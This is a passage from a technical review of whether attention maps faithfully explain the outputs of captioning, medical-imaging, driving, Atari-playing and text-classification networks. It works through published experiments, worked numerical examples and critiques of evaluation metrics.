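Ramanishka and colleagues dispute that built-in maps require no extra work. If a captioning network wouldn't otherwise use attention, researchers have to design and train an extra layer to produce the maps. The paper's own network, which has no attention layer, scored 18.3 on METEOR on Flickr30k, compared with 18.5 for soft attention.

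Attention weights limit what the network could have used from the image at a given step, but the region with the largest weight was not necessarily the main reason for the output. The limit is also incomplete in the model of Xu and colleagues, because its LSTM starts from an average of all the region features and so can use some information from regions with little weight.

### Reading mistakes in captions

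Xu and colleagues used the maps to understand wrong captions. Their soft-attention network described one photograph as "a woman holding a clock in her hand" and another as "a man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". For each mistake, they showed the map for one word. They concluded that such maps can give an intuition about why the mistake happened. They also reported that the learned matches between words and regions agree very strongly with human intuition.

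This is a judgement by eye, made without masking the attended object or changing the weights to see whether "clock" would disappear. If the map for "clock" is bright over something round, the obvious explanation is that the network mistook it for a clock. But Ramanishka and colleagues raise another possibility for captioning networks in general. A word may appear because it is a likely continuation of the sentence. "A woman holding a" has to continue somehow, and the network will distribute its attention over the photograph whether or not the photograph determines the next word.

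In the Flickr30k Entities collection, people drew boxes around the things that each noun phrase in a caption refers to. A metric called attention correctness measures how well the maps match these objects by adding up the attention weight inside the box. Soft attention scores 0.387, compared with 0.321 for giving every region the same weight, according to figures that Ramanishka and colleagues take from earlier work. On average, about 61% of soft attention's weight fell outside the box. Training the attention on the boxes raised the score to 0.433.

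Ramanishka and colleagues scored 0.473 with a post-hoc method on a network that has no attention layer. They feed the network only one region's feature and record the probability q of the word in question. The region's loss is log(1/q), so a region that gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Regions with lower losses appear brighter on the map. The encoders also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method. On another measure, the brightest point on their maps fell inside the box 50.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the centre of the photograph.

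Both measures test whether a map highlights the object named in the phrase. If a network writes "surfboard" because it recognises the sea, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly. Ramanishka and colleagues describe something like this in a video that their network captioned "a woman is skating on the snow". The map for "skating" highlighted the snow and little of the person, which they think could explain the mistake. Their interpretation is somewhat better supported than those of Xu and colleagues, because the map shows how each region affected the prediction of the word when the network was given only that region.

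### Glimpses of the brain

Wood and colleagues adapted DRAM to three-dimensional brain scans. Their model, NEURO-DRAM, takes six glimpses of 40 × 40 × 40 voxels, each about 1.6% of the scan, and then classifies the person as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease. Its upper recurrent layer starts from clinical data, including age, a genetic marker and cognitive test scores, instead of DRAM's coarse view of the image. As in DRAM, this starting input should affect the classification only through the choice of glimpses.

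On 70 test scans from 70 people, NEURO-DRAM was 98.5% accurate, which amounts to one mistake. A convolutional network that received the whole scan scored 87.5%. (That figure is supposed to be the average of the network's sensitivity and specificity, but those were reported as 86% and 82%, which average 84%.) On scans of 230 people from another database, NEURO-DRAM scored 99.8% and the convolutional network 71.3%.

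The scanpaths begin in the medial temporal lobe and move back towards the temporoparietal cortex. Along the way, the glimpses cover the hippocampus, the parahippocampal gyrus, the lateral ventricles and the parietal cortex. Alzheimer's disease is known to affect these areas, and radiologists use standard scales to grade tissue loss in two of them. Wood and colleagues infer that the model works similarly to a radiologist. They also suggest that scanpaths for less well understood disorders could reveal new signs of disease.

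They tested part of this by blanking the scans and leaving only the clinical data. Accuracy fell to 54%, about chance, and they concluded that the model relies on the images. However, the main text reports no experiment that removed the hippocampus from the glimpses or moved the glimpses elsewhere, so the evidence that the model used the hippocampus is that the glimpses included it.

The blanking test also cannot rule out that the classifier infers the diagnosis from where the glimpses land. The policy receives cognitive scores, which are closely related to the diagnosis. It could learn to send the glimpses to one place for people with poor scores and to another for everyone else. The classifier could then recognise the place from its anatomy and give the right diagnosis without detecting any disease. This strategy would also fail on blank scans, which have no anatomy to recognise, so the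 test would not expose it. Nothing in the results indicates that NEURO-DRAM does this, but pairing each scan with another person's clinical data would be a better check.

A simpler reason for caution about what the scanpath explains is that Wood and colleagues first warped every scan to fit a standard template, which puts the hippocampus at nearly the same coordinates in everyone. A policy could therefore follow almost the same route each time. Readers would learn something about Alzheimer's disease in general from such a route, but very little about why a particular patient received the diagnosis.

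### Masking what a driving network attends to

Kim and Canny went further and tested the attended regions one by one. Their network receives video from a camera behind a car's windscreen and predicts how sharply the human driver is turning. The encoder divides each frame into a 10 × 20 grid, and an LSTM produces the attention weights. The network passes on all 200 weighted features in their grid positions instead of averaging them as the captioning network does, which made its predictions considerably more accurate.

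Adding attention did not make steering less accurate on the Comma.ai dataset. The average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.58 degrees for the same network without it. The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and cars ahead. But when Kim and Canny strengthened the coverage penalty, attention spread over visibly wider areas while the error hardly changed. A broad map may therefore reflect the penalty setting chosen before training as much as what the network needs to see to steer.

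To find which attended areas mattered to the prediction, one study scattered 500 random points per frame, with more where attention was high. A clustering algorithm grouped the points into blobs, both within and across neighbouring frames. The study then masked each blob in turn and kept it on the map only if masking it affected the prediction. This removed 62% of the blobs on Comma.ai and 58% on a second dataset.

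Kim and Canny don't regard the removed blobs as faults in the attention. They give the example of a bush where a road sign often stands. The network has to attend to that place to determine that there is no sign, much as a person glances at something to find out what it is. On this account, the raw attention map shows where the network looked for evidence, and the filtered map shows where it found some.

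The percentages depend on how the masking works, which the paper describes in two ways. In the introduction, a blob's attention weights are set to zero, while in the method section its pixels are. Setting the weights to zero removes the selected features without changing the image, whereas setting the pixels to zero blackens part of the image, which changes the features and can shift the attention elsewhere. The method section also refers to a decrease in prediction performance. By that standard, a blob that pulled the steering in the wrong direction could count as spurious, because removing it improves the prediction. Finally, the blobs are masked one at a time. If the left and right lane markings carry the same information, the network may need only one of them, and both would be removed from the map.

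Later work on driving found the raw maps less useful as explanations. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) adds ordinary soft attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet and reports "vague and verbose attention maps" that did not make the network more interpretable.

### Trip wires in Atari games

Mott and colleagues' agent plays Atari games from the screen image. At each step, an LSTM produces four queries, each with its own attention map over a 27 × 20 grid. The agent's median score across 57 games was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a network without attention.

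Mott and colleagues use the maps to describe several strategies. In Ms Pacman, the attention runs along the corridors ahead of the player, which they interpret as scanning possible routes for ghosts. In Space Invaders, two bright spots move with the player's ship, one on each side. When a bullet crosses one of these spots, which they call "trip wires", the ship moves the other way.

One of three tests of the maps pasted a fish into the image in the game Seaquest. The fish entered from the left at the start of an episode, where none had ever appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish survived because it was in the image but not in the game itself, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent had not merely memorised when enemies arrive. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a network without attention might also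 shoot at an unexpected fish.

They also blurred small parts of the screen and measured how much the agent's choices changed. In Ms Pacman, the sensitive areas corresponded well to the attention maps. One of the four maps matched the areas that affected the choice of action, and another matched those that affected the agent's estimate of its future score.

In the remaining test, which bears most directly on whether faint areas matter, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and let the agent keep playing. Its score was 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms Pacman, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points over fifteen runs. So, at least in these games, the agent got most of its information from the bright areas, and a viewer can ignore the dark ones. It is still unclear which bright area mattered,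 and for what.

None of the tests addresses the trip wires. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that this is typical. They searched 90 papers on game-playing agents and collected 46 claims that rested on saliency maps of some kind. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and three came with further experimental evidence. Nine of the 46 rested on attention maps, and none of those nine came with such evidence.

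Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the saliency map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. When they shifted the bricks and the gap sideways, the bright area did not consistently follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was bright on the map throughout. Changing the score hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. Enemies also seemed to become brighter on the map as they approached the player, but measurements showed no such relation.

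These experiments used gradient, blurring and object-masking maps on agents without recurrence, so they don't show that attention maps fail in the same way. They are still relevant to Mott and colleagues because inferring a strategy from a bright spot is the same step for any kind of map. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such explanations in a form that could be shown to be false. To test the trip-wire explanation, one could send a bullet through the bright spot that will miss the ship, and another towards the ship that avoids the spot. If the spot works as a trip wire, the ship should dodge the harmless bullet and be slow to dodge the dangerous one.

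### The Continuous Thought Machine

*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) extends this use of attention maps from game strategies to reasoning. It describes Sakana AI's Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), a network that runs through many internal steps, called ticks. The paper treats the movement of the CTM's attention as a view of how the network works towards an answer.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses the ImageNet version, which has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks. A convolutional encoder processes the photograph once and produces 196 region features, which then stay fixed. The model keeps a running record of how strongly pairs of neurons have been active together. One part of this record generates the attention query, and another produces the class scores. The attention output changes the neurons' activity, which changes the record and therefore the next query.

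After the encoder has run, information from the photograph reaches this process only through attention, so the case for built-in explanation is stronger here than for the captioning network. But the first map has to be interpreted differently from the others, because the neurons start in the same learned state for every photograph and so always produce the same first query. The first map therefore shows how a query fixed by training responds to this photograph's features, and doesn't reflect any reasoning about what the photograph contains.

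*Continuous Thought Machines* claims in its conclusion that the model's internal processing is easier to interpret, citing the methodical way it solves mazes and parity problems (deciding whether a count is odd or even). It also claims that the model forms internal maps and can attend to specific parts of the input without positional embeddings, the extra numbers that normally encode where each region lies. A model that succeeds without them must work out positions in some other way. The interpretability claim rests on watching the model solve the problems, and the conclusion cites no intervention for any of these claims, such as redirecting the attention and checking whether the answer changes.

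A maze would suit such an experiment. When the attention reaches a junction, the experimenter could force it down the wrong branch and see whether the model's route follows. If the route stayed correct, the attention would probably reflect a decision the network had already made elsewhere.

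## Can a region have a large weight and little effect?

A region's effect on the output depends on both its attention weight and how its feature changes the score. An attention map shows only the weight, so the brightest region can have almost no effect on the answer. In a recurrent network, information from the photograph also reaches the output through the hidden state, and each region's feature depends on pixels far outside its own cell.

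### Weight multiplied by value

Suppose a network's score for the word "dog" is linear in the context vector, so that the score is w·z for some learned vector w. Because z = Σ α_i a_i,

score = Σ_i α_i (w·a_i).

Region i contributes its weight multiplied by w·a_i, which the map doesn't show. The table gives an example with three regions, whose contributions add up to a score of 0.26.

| Region | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score without the region |
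|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Telephone box | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.40 | 0.73 |

The pavement has twice the dog's weight but contributes a tenth as much to the score. The telephone box is nearly dark on the map, yet it lowers the score almost seven times as much as the pavement raises it.

The last column shows the score after removing one region and rescaling the other weights so that they again sum to one. Without the pavement, the dog has a weight of 0.75 and the telephone box 0.25, which gives 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50. So the score rises, even though the pavement's contribution was positive. If S is the original score and v_i the region's value, removing region i changes the score by

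α_i(S − v_i)/(1 − α_i).

The pavement's value of 0.1 is below the average of 0.26, so it lowers the average. But if we set its weight to zero and left the other weights alone, the score would fall to 0.20. Whether the pavement raises or lowers the score therefore depends on how we remove it, which matters for experiments that alter the weights of trained models.

The values also differ from word to word. For "street", the pavement might have a value of 3.0 and contribute 1.8, so the same map would be a good guide. A softmax over words depends only on the differences between their scores, so a region that adds 0.6 to the scores of both "dog" and "bicycle" doesn't help the network choose between them.

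A region's weight is a good guide to its contribution when all regions have similar values, or when one region has nearly all the weight. A weight close to zero keeps a region's contribution small unless its value is very large. But neither the softmax nor the training loss guarantees that regions have similar values.

In the captioning network of Xu and colleagues, the context vector affects the word scores directly through a linear layer, so each region's direct contribution to a word's score is easy to compute. It is the gate times α_i times the dot product of a_i with that word's row of L_oL_z. Drawing this contribution instead of α_i would give each word its own map, with positive and negative regions. The map would still leave out the context vector's indirect, nonlinear effect through the LSTM.

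Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Explain and Improve*, that attention maps in captioning networks can locate objects but can't show whether a region counts for or against a word. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a word's score back through the network and gives each pixel and each preceding word a positive or negative share. They also fine-tuned captioning networks by scaling up the features that supported a word and scaling down those that opposed it. This made the networks more precise when naming common objects without lowering their overall caption scores, which suggests that the signs contain useful information that the attention weights lack.

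### Words that don't need the current map

Xu and colleagues' network computes each word's score by adding three terms, which come from the previous word, the hidden state and the context vector. Suppose the caption so far is "a dog beside a parked", and the score of "bicycle" gets 1.2 from the previous word, 1.5 from the hidden state and 0.3 from the context vector. Some region will still be bright on the map, but the network might well choose "bicycle" without any context vector at this step, because few words are likely to follow "parked" and the hidden state may retain information about the bicycle from an earlier step.

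In *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018) measured how much captioning networks without attention depend on the photograph. They trained four recurrent designs on COCO and computed the gradient of each word's probability with respect to the image vector. In nine-word captions, the gradient peaked at the second and last words, which were nouns 77% and 89% of the time, but the peak at the last word was lower. Tanti and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the longer caption making the next word easier to predict from the text alone.

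The output was about ten times as sensitive to the previous word as to the image. This ratio is rough, because image vectors and word vectors can have different scales. A second test avoids this problem by swapping in a very different photograph while keeping the preceding words. The predicted probabilities changed most at the positions where nouns were common. The photograph therefore mattered much more for some words than for others, but an attention network produces a map for every word.

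Some networks include the text in the attention step. In one design that Sun and colleagues analyse, the softmax covers the image regions plus a "sentinel", a vector computed from the LSTM's memory. If the sentinel's weight is 0.8, the regions together contribute only 0.2 of the context vector. The usual map rescales the regions' weights to sum to one, so it looks the same as it would if the sentinel's weight were zero.

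The sentinel's share doesn't cleanly separate text from image either. In the captioning networks that Sun and colleagues describe, the LSTM receives the average of all region features at every word, so the sentinel can carry some image information. Xu and colleagues provide the average only once, to compute the LSTM's initial state.

A network can write good captions even if it receives the image only once. One of the four designs that Tanti and colleagues tested uses the image only as the initial state of the recurrent network, and its sensitivity to the image fell steeply over the caption. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that this design loses the most visual information of those compared but writes the best captions. The network of Xu and colleagues is similar to this design with attention added, so it could in principle write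 "dog" from its initial state while attending mostly to the telephone box. We can't tell from the architecture alone how often this happens.

### How much of the image one cell covers

A convolutional encoder computes each region feature from an area called the receptive field, which is much larger than the feature's own cell. The calculation so far does not account for this. A 3 × 3 filter covers 3 × 3 pixels, and each further 3 × 3 layer adds two pixels to the width and height, so three layers cover 7 × 7 pixels, the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). Pooling speeds up this growth. After a 2 × 2 pooling layer halves the resolution, neighbouring positions are two pixels apart in the photograph, so each later 3 × 3 layer adds four pixels instead of two.

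VGG-19, the encoder that Xu and colleagues used, has five blocks of 3 × 3 convolutional layers, with a pooling layer after each block. The four pooling layers before the last block add 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels to the width of the receptive field, in addition to what the convolutions add.

| Block | Layers | Pixels added per layer | Receptive field at the end of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
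| 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 116 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 252 |

A feature from the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 252 pixels wide, although its grid cell is only 16 pixels wide and the photograph is 224. The features for the four cells in the middle of the grid depend on the whole photograph. A corner cell's receptive field extends 134 pixels in from the two nearest edges and covers about 36% of the photograph.

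"Show, Attend and Tell" is slightly ambiguous about the layer, calling it "the fourth convolutional layer before max pooling" and elsewhere the top convolutional layer. A 14 × 14 grid requires four poolings, so the layer must be in block 5, where the fourth layer is the last. If "fourth before" is counted backwards from the final pooling, the layer is the first in the block, and its receptive field is 156 pixels wide, still almost ten times the width of a cell.

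Most of the influence comes from a smaller area near the centre of the field, because pixels there have more paths to the feature. With three 3-wide layers in one dimension, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the feature. In two dimensions, the centre pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved that for many simplified networks the influence approaches a Gaussian as layers are added. The Gaussian's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly, so the effective field takes up a shrinking share of the theoretical one.

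They also measured the effective field in a network for labelling street scenes. Its output grid has one position per 16 pixels, like the captioning encoder's. The theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after. That network had skip connections, which make effective fields smaller, so the ratio may differ for VGG.

We can roughly estimate the field's width in VGG-19 by assuming that every filter weights its inputs equally and that pooling averages them. Adding the variances of all the layers then gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 30 pixels. Luo and colleagues measure the field out to two standard deviations on each side, which would make it about 120 pixels wide. Trained filters don't weight their inputs equally, so the real width could differ quite a bit.

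Even a receptive field 120 pixels wide spans more than seven cells, so the feature of a bright cell on the dog's ear may depend partly on a bicycle 50 pixels away. The telephone box can affect the caption even when its own cells have no weight, because neighbouring cells partly encode it.

### Do the maps fall on the named object?

In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) tested whether the attention maps of a captioning network like that of Xu and colleagues at least fall on the right objects. The COCO dataset provides boxes around 80 kinds of object, and the network doesn't receive these boxes in training. Pandey and colleagues matched each kind by hand with words, such as "man" and "girl" for people. Whenever the network produced one of these words, they enlarged its attention map to 224 × 224 pixels and computed the cosine between the map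 and a mask with ones inside the object's box and zeros outside. The cosine is 1 if the map is uniform inside the box and zero elsewhere, and 0 if the two don't overlap.

The average cosine was 0.54 for the network's maps and 0.24 for maps with 20 random cells set to one and the other 176 to zero. Pandey and colleagues conclude that attention aligns significantly with the objects.

However, this comparison is biased against the random maps, because the cosine penalises a map for being sparse. In one of the paper's own examples, the object is in the top left of four cells. A "bad" map with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 scores about 0.6, while picking one cell at random scores 0.25 on average. The bad map hardly selects anything, yet it beats the random one by more than the trained network does.

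We can also estimate what a completely uniform map would have scored on COCO. Its cosine with a box covering a share p of the photograph is √p. The average for 20 random cells is √(20p/196), which is 3.1 times smaller for any size of box. A random score of 0.24 implies about 0.75 for the uniform map if enlarging a map turns each cell into a flat square, or about 0.53 if it blends neighbouring cells linearly. The network's 0.54 is therefore no evidence that its full maps locate objects better than a uniform map would.

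For a fairer comparison, Pandey and colleagues also set the 20 highest cells of each attention map to one and the rest to zero, which makes the maps as sparse as the random ones. These maps scored 0.43, so the highest cells tend to fall on the named object more often than random cells do. Some doubt remains because photographers put objects near the middle, and the baselines did not include a central patch. In the comparison by Ramanishka and colleagues, choosing the centre of the photograph was almost as accurate as choosing the brightest point on their maps.

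### Mosaics with one relevant tile

In a photograph, nobody knows exactly which regions should determine a word. Pandey and colleagues therefore used mosaics of nine tiles in which only one tile determines the label. As in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's similar five-image task, one network (the focus network) scores the tiles, another classifies their weighted average, and training uses only the labels. After training, Pandey and colleagues checked how often the relevant tile had the highest weight, which I will call correct focus.

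A network can label every mosaic correctly and still focus on the wrong tile about 30% of the time. This happened in three different ways in demonstrations where each tile was a point in a plane and the networks trained on 200 mosaics.

In the first case, a good solution exists but training doesn't find it. The focus network learns to score two of the three relevant classes above the background and the third below it. When a mosaic contains the third class, most of the weight goes to background tiles. The classifier learns to predict the third class when the average contains neither of the other two. Accuracy reaches 100%, but the focus is correct in about 67% of mosaics. For example, if the relevant classes were cars, planes and birds, and birds scored below the background, the map for "bird" might highlight a background tile showing a frog.

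The second arises when the focus network is too simple to pick out the right tiles. Suppose each tile is a single number, near 0 for background, +5 for cars and −5 for birds, and the focus network can only give more weight to larger numbers or to smaller ones. If it gives more weight to larger ones, birds get the least weight, so the weighted average is near 5 for an image with a car and near 0 for an image with a bird. The classification network can then label every image correctly by treating values near 0 as birds, even though those values come from background.

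In the third case, the classifier is powerful enough to work without focus. Suppose background tiles are near 0, cars are +9 and planes are −9. With equal weights of 1/9, the average is about +1 or −1, and its sign gives the label. The classifier can learn this before the focus network has changed much, which leaves little error to correct.

Unlike the pavement, which had a large weight but contributed little, the background tiles in these failures may contribute a great deal, because the classifier receives an average made up mostly of them. The map for "bird" that highlights a frog may accurately record what the network used. But a reader would wrongly conclude that the network detected bird-like features in the frog, when the useful evidence was the absence of cars and planes. Correct focus therefore tests whether the map points to the evidence for the label, and tests faithfulness only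 indirectly.

### Making the weights sparser

In preliminary experiments, Pandey and colleagues noticed that the weights were usually spread over several tiles when the focus was wrong but the label was right, which suggested forcing the network to use fewer tiles. The softmax never gives a region a weight of exactly zero, but sparsemax can. It finds the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores, by subtracting the same threshold from every score and replacing negative results with zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The softmax would give 0.42, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.15.

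They compared this and other methods on mosaics of small photographs. Cars, planes and birds were the relevant classes, and seven other classes served as background. Spherical softmax uses the square of each score instead of its exponential. The entropy penalty keeps the ordinary softmax but penalises diffuse weights during training. The table shows percentages and the average number of tiles with a weight above 0.01. "Pixels" means the network averaged the tiles themselves, and "features" means it averaged the vectors from the sixth layer of the focus network.

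| Method | Accuracy, pixels | Correct focus, pixels | Tiles, pixels | Accuracy, features | Correct focus, features | Tiles, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 4.2 | 95.1 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| Softmax, entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 3.5 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 3.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 1.9 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 2.6 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 4.8 |
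| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 1.3 | 74.5 | 86.5 | 1.5 |

With averaged pixels, correct focus was almost twelve percentage points higher with sparsemax than with softmax, while accuracy hardly changed. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate but differ considerably in how often their maps point to the relevant tile.

The advantage disappeared with averaged features, where sparsemax reached 85.5% and softmax 86.2%. This setting is closer to captioning, because Xu and colleagues also average features. Averaging pixels instead superimposes photographs, which seldom happens in practice.

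The improvement in focus also doesn't seem to come from sparsity. The entropy penalty reduced the number of tiles without any gain, and spherical softmax had the best focus with averaged features while spreading its weight over as many tiles as the ordinary softmax. Sparse weights have a different benefit: a region with a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing to the context vector. But they don't make weights equal to contributions. If two regions have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 0.1 and 2.0, the region with the larger weight still contributes much less (0.07 compared with 0.6).

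Hard attention had better focus than the softmax on pixels, but lower accuracy. In training, this version calculates the loss for each tile separately and weights it, instead of sampling a tile. Training the classifier this way takes about nine times as much computation. The trained network classifies only the highest-scoring tile.

On a simpler set of mosaics made of points in a plane, Pandey and colleagues report 97.3% accuracy for hard attention with 12.1% correct focus, about the one in nine expected by chance. These figures are hard to reconcile. A background tile carries no information about the label, apart from the fact that it was selected. With three equally common labels, the network could classify at most a third of all mosaics correctly from background tiles. Adding the 12.1% with correct focus gives a total of about 45%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the network made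 its predictions in some other way, so the result is poor evidence that hard attention focuses badly.

### Why training stops short of correct focus

To explain why soft attention often gives the relevant tile only a moderate weight, Vashisht and Ramaswamy calculated how strongly each kind of training increases the weight in a setting simple enough to solve. In this setting, each label has one fixed vector, these vectors are at right angles to one another and to the background, and both networks are linear.

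Let α be the weight of the relevant tile, C the number of labels, and μ the margin by which the classifier scores the correct label above the others when given the relevant tile alone. Under soft attention, the background dilutes the margin to αμ, and the loss is

L_soft = log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−αμ)).

Under hard attention, the classifier processes the relevant tile with probability α and otherwise has to guess, so the average loss is

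L_hard = α log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−μ)) + (1 − α) log C.

A better classifier can bring the soft loss as close to zero as we like at any positive α, because a large μ makes up for a small weight. The hard loss stays above (1 − α) log C however good the classifier is.

The incentive to improve the focus is the rate at which the loss falls as α rises. For soft attention, it is μ(C − 1)/(e^(αμ) + C − 1). For hard attention, it is log C − log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−μ)), which doesn't depend on α once the classifier is fixed. The values for three labels and μ = 10 are as follows.

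| Weight of the relevant tile | Soft loss | Soft incentive | Hard loss | Hard incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.51 | 3.97 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

Soft attention initially gives the focus a stronger training signal than hard attention does, but that signal has almost vanished by the time the relevant tile has half the weight. In this idealised setting, training would still eventually make the focus correct and confident, but real training ends after a limited time.

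With hard attention, by contrast, training does little to improve the focus until the classifier is good, and the classifier improves slowly at first because most of the tiles it receives are background. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found that the trained networks tended to give the relevant tile either a high weight or a very low one. The focus improved enough on some mosaics to keep improving, but never began to improve on others.

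They therefore tried training with soft attention first and switching to hard attention later. They counted the mosaics in which both the probability of the correct label and the weight of the relevant tile were high. With five photographs per mosaic, the share was 37.1% for soft attention, with an accuracy of 75.3%. Hard attention reached 37.8% with an accuracy of 63.3%, and the combination reached 59.0% with an accuracy of 76.6%. Training on the exact average of predictions did slightly better than the combination, at 62.0% and 77.9%, but it requires classifying every tile separately. On another set of mosaics, with twenty tiles drawn from a collection with 100 kinds of image, the combination was no better than soft attention.

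The combination also helped very little in captioning. Vashisht and Ramaswamy adapted the measure to COCO by using the overlap between the map and the object's box, and lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3. Soft attention scored 23.2%. The combination raised this to 24.2% but lowered BLEU-4 from 20.9 to 20.4. Hard attention alone scored 11.1%, with a BLEU-4 of 10.4. Xu and colleagues had reached a BLEU-4 of 25.0 with hard attention on COCO, so this network was probably far from fully trained. All the methods had the same computing time, which puts hard attention at a disadvantage because it learns slowly at the start.

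## Do attention weights pass tests of faithfulness?

Researchers have mostly tested the faithfulness of attention weights on recurrent networks that classify text, and they disagree about the results. In a typical text classifier, an LSTM processes the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. Soft attention gives each hidden state a weight, and a linear classifier receives the weighted average. The captioning network of Xu and colleagues instead has a convolutional encoder before the attention step and the LSTM after it. This difference matters because a word's hidden state in the text classifier can contain information from the whole text before it gets a weight.

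### Other measures of importance and other weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should change the prediction.

To test the first expectation, they compared the attention weights with two other measures. One is the size of the gradient of the output with respect to each word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other is leave-one-out, which deletes a word, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. The weights and the two measures each rank the words of a text, and Kendall's τ compares two rankings. It is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about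 0. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

The table shows the average τ between attention weights and each measure for some of the datasets, with one number for each of the two classes. In the last column, the encoder processes each word separately instead of using an LSTM.

| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | No recurrence, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
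| Sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia in hospital records | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The average correlation was below 0.5 on every dataset with an LSTM, and much higher without recurrence. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlation because each hidden state can depend on every word, while the heat map shows that state's weight on a single word.

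Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is close to random, which lowers Kendall's τ. The same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but on nearly all datasets those two agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Noise therefore probably doesn't fully explain attention's low correlations, although, as Jain and Wallace say, neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are the ground truth.

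To test the second expectation, they kept a trained network's hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, and the network gave the review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. In many texts across the datasets, shuffling made little difference even though a single word had a large weight.

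They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the film review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and again gave a score of 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. The main exception was the records of patients whom the network classified as diabetic. Changing the weights for these records did change the output, probably because a few words are nearly decisive.

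Jain and Wallace conclude that a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading, since a map highlighting "was" fits the prediction equally well. Their argument assumes that an explanation should be exclusive, meaning that a very different map would have led to a different output. That is sometimes too strict. Suppose the dog in the street photograph fills two cells, and moving weight from one to the other leaves the word "dog" just as probable. Both maps would be correct, because either cell is enough to identify the dog. It would be more worrying if all the weight moved to the telephone box and the network still wrote "dog".

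### Uniform weights, seeds and trained adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. They argued that attention provides one of possibly several explanations, so the existence of another doesn't make it wrong. They also objected that the adversarial search set the weights directly and separately for each text, ignoring the parameters that normally compute them. The search's success is not surprising, since an average IMDB review gave it 179 weights to adjust, one per word, and only the classifier's single output number to preserve.

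This objection is effective against the claim that the adversarial map is an equally good explanation, because the trained network would never have produced that map. It is less effective against the shuffling result. If shuffling the weights barely changes the output, then their placement didn't determine the output, whether or not the network could have produced the shuffled weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They first trained the same network with the attention weights fixed to be uniform. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only slightly. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets from the later tests because a network that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

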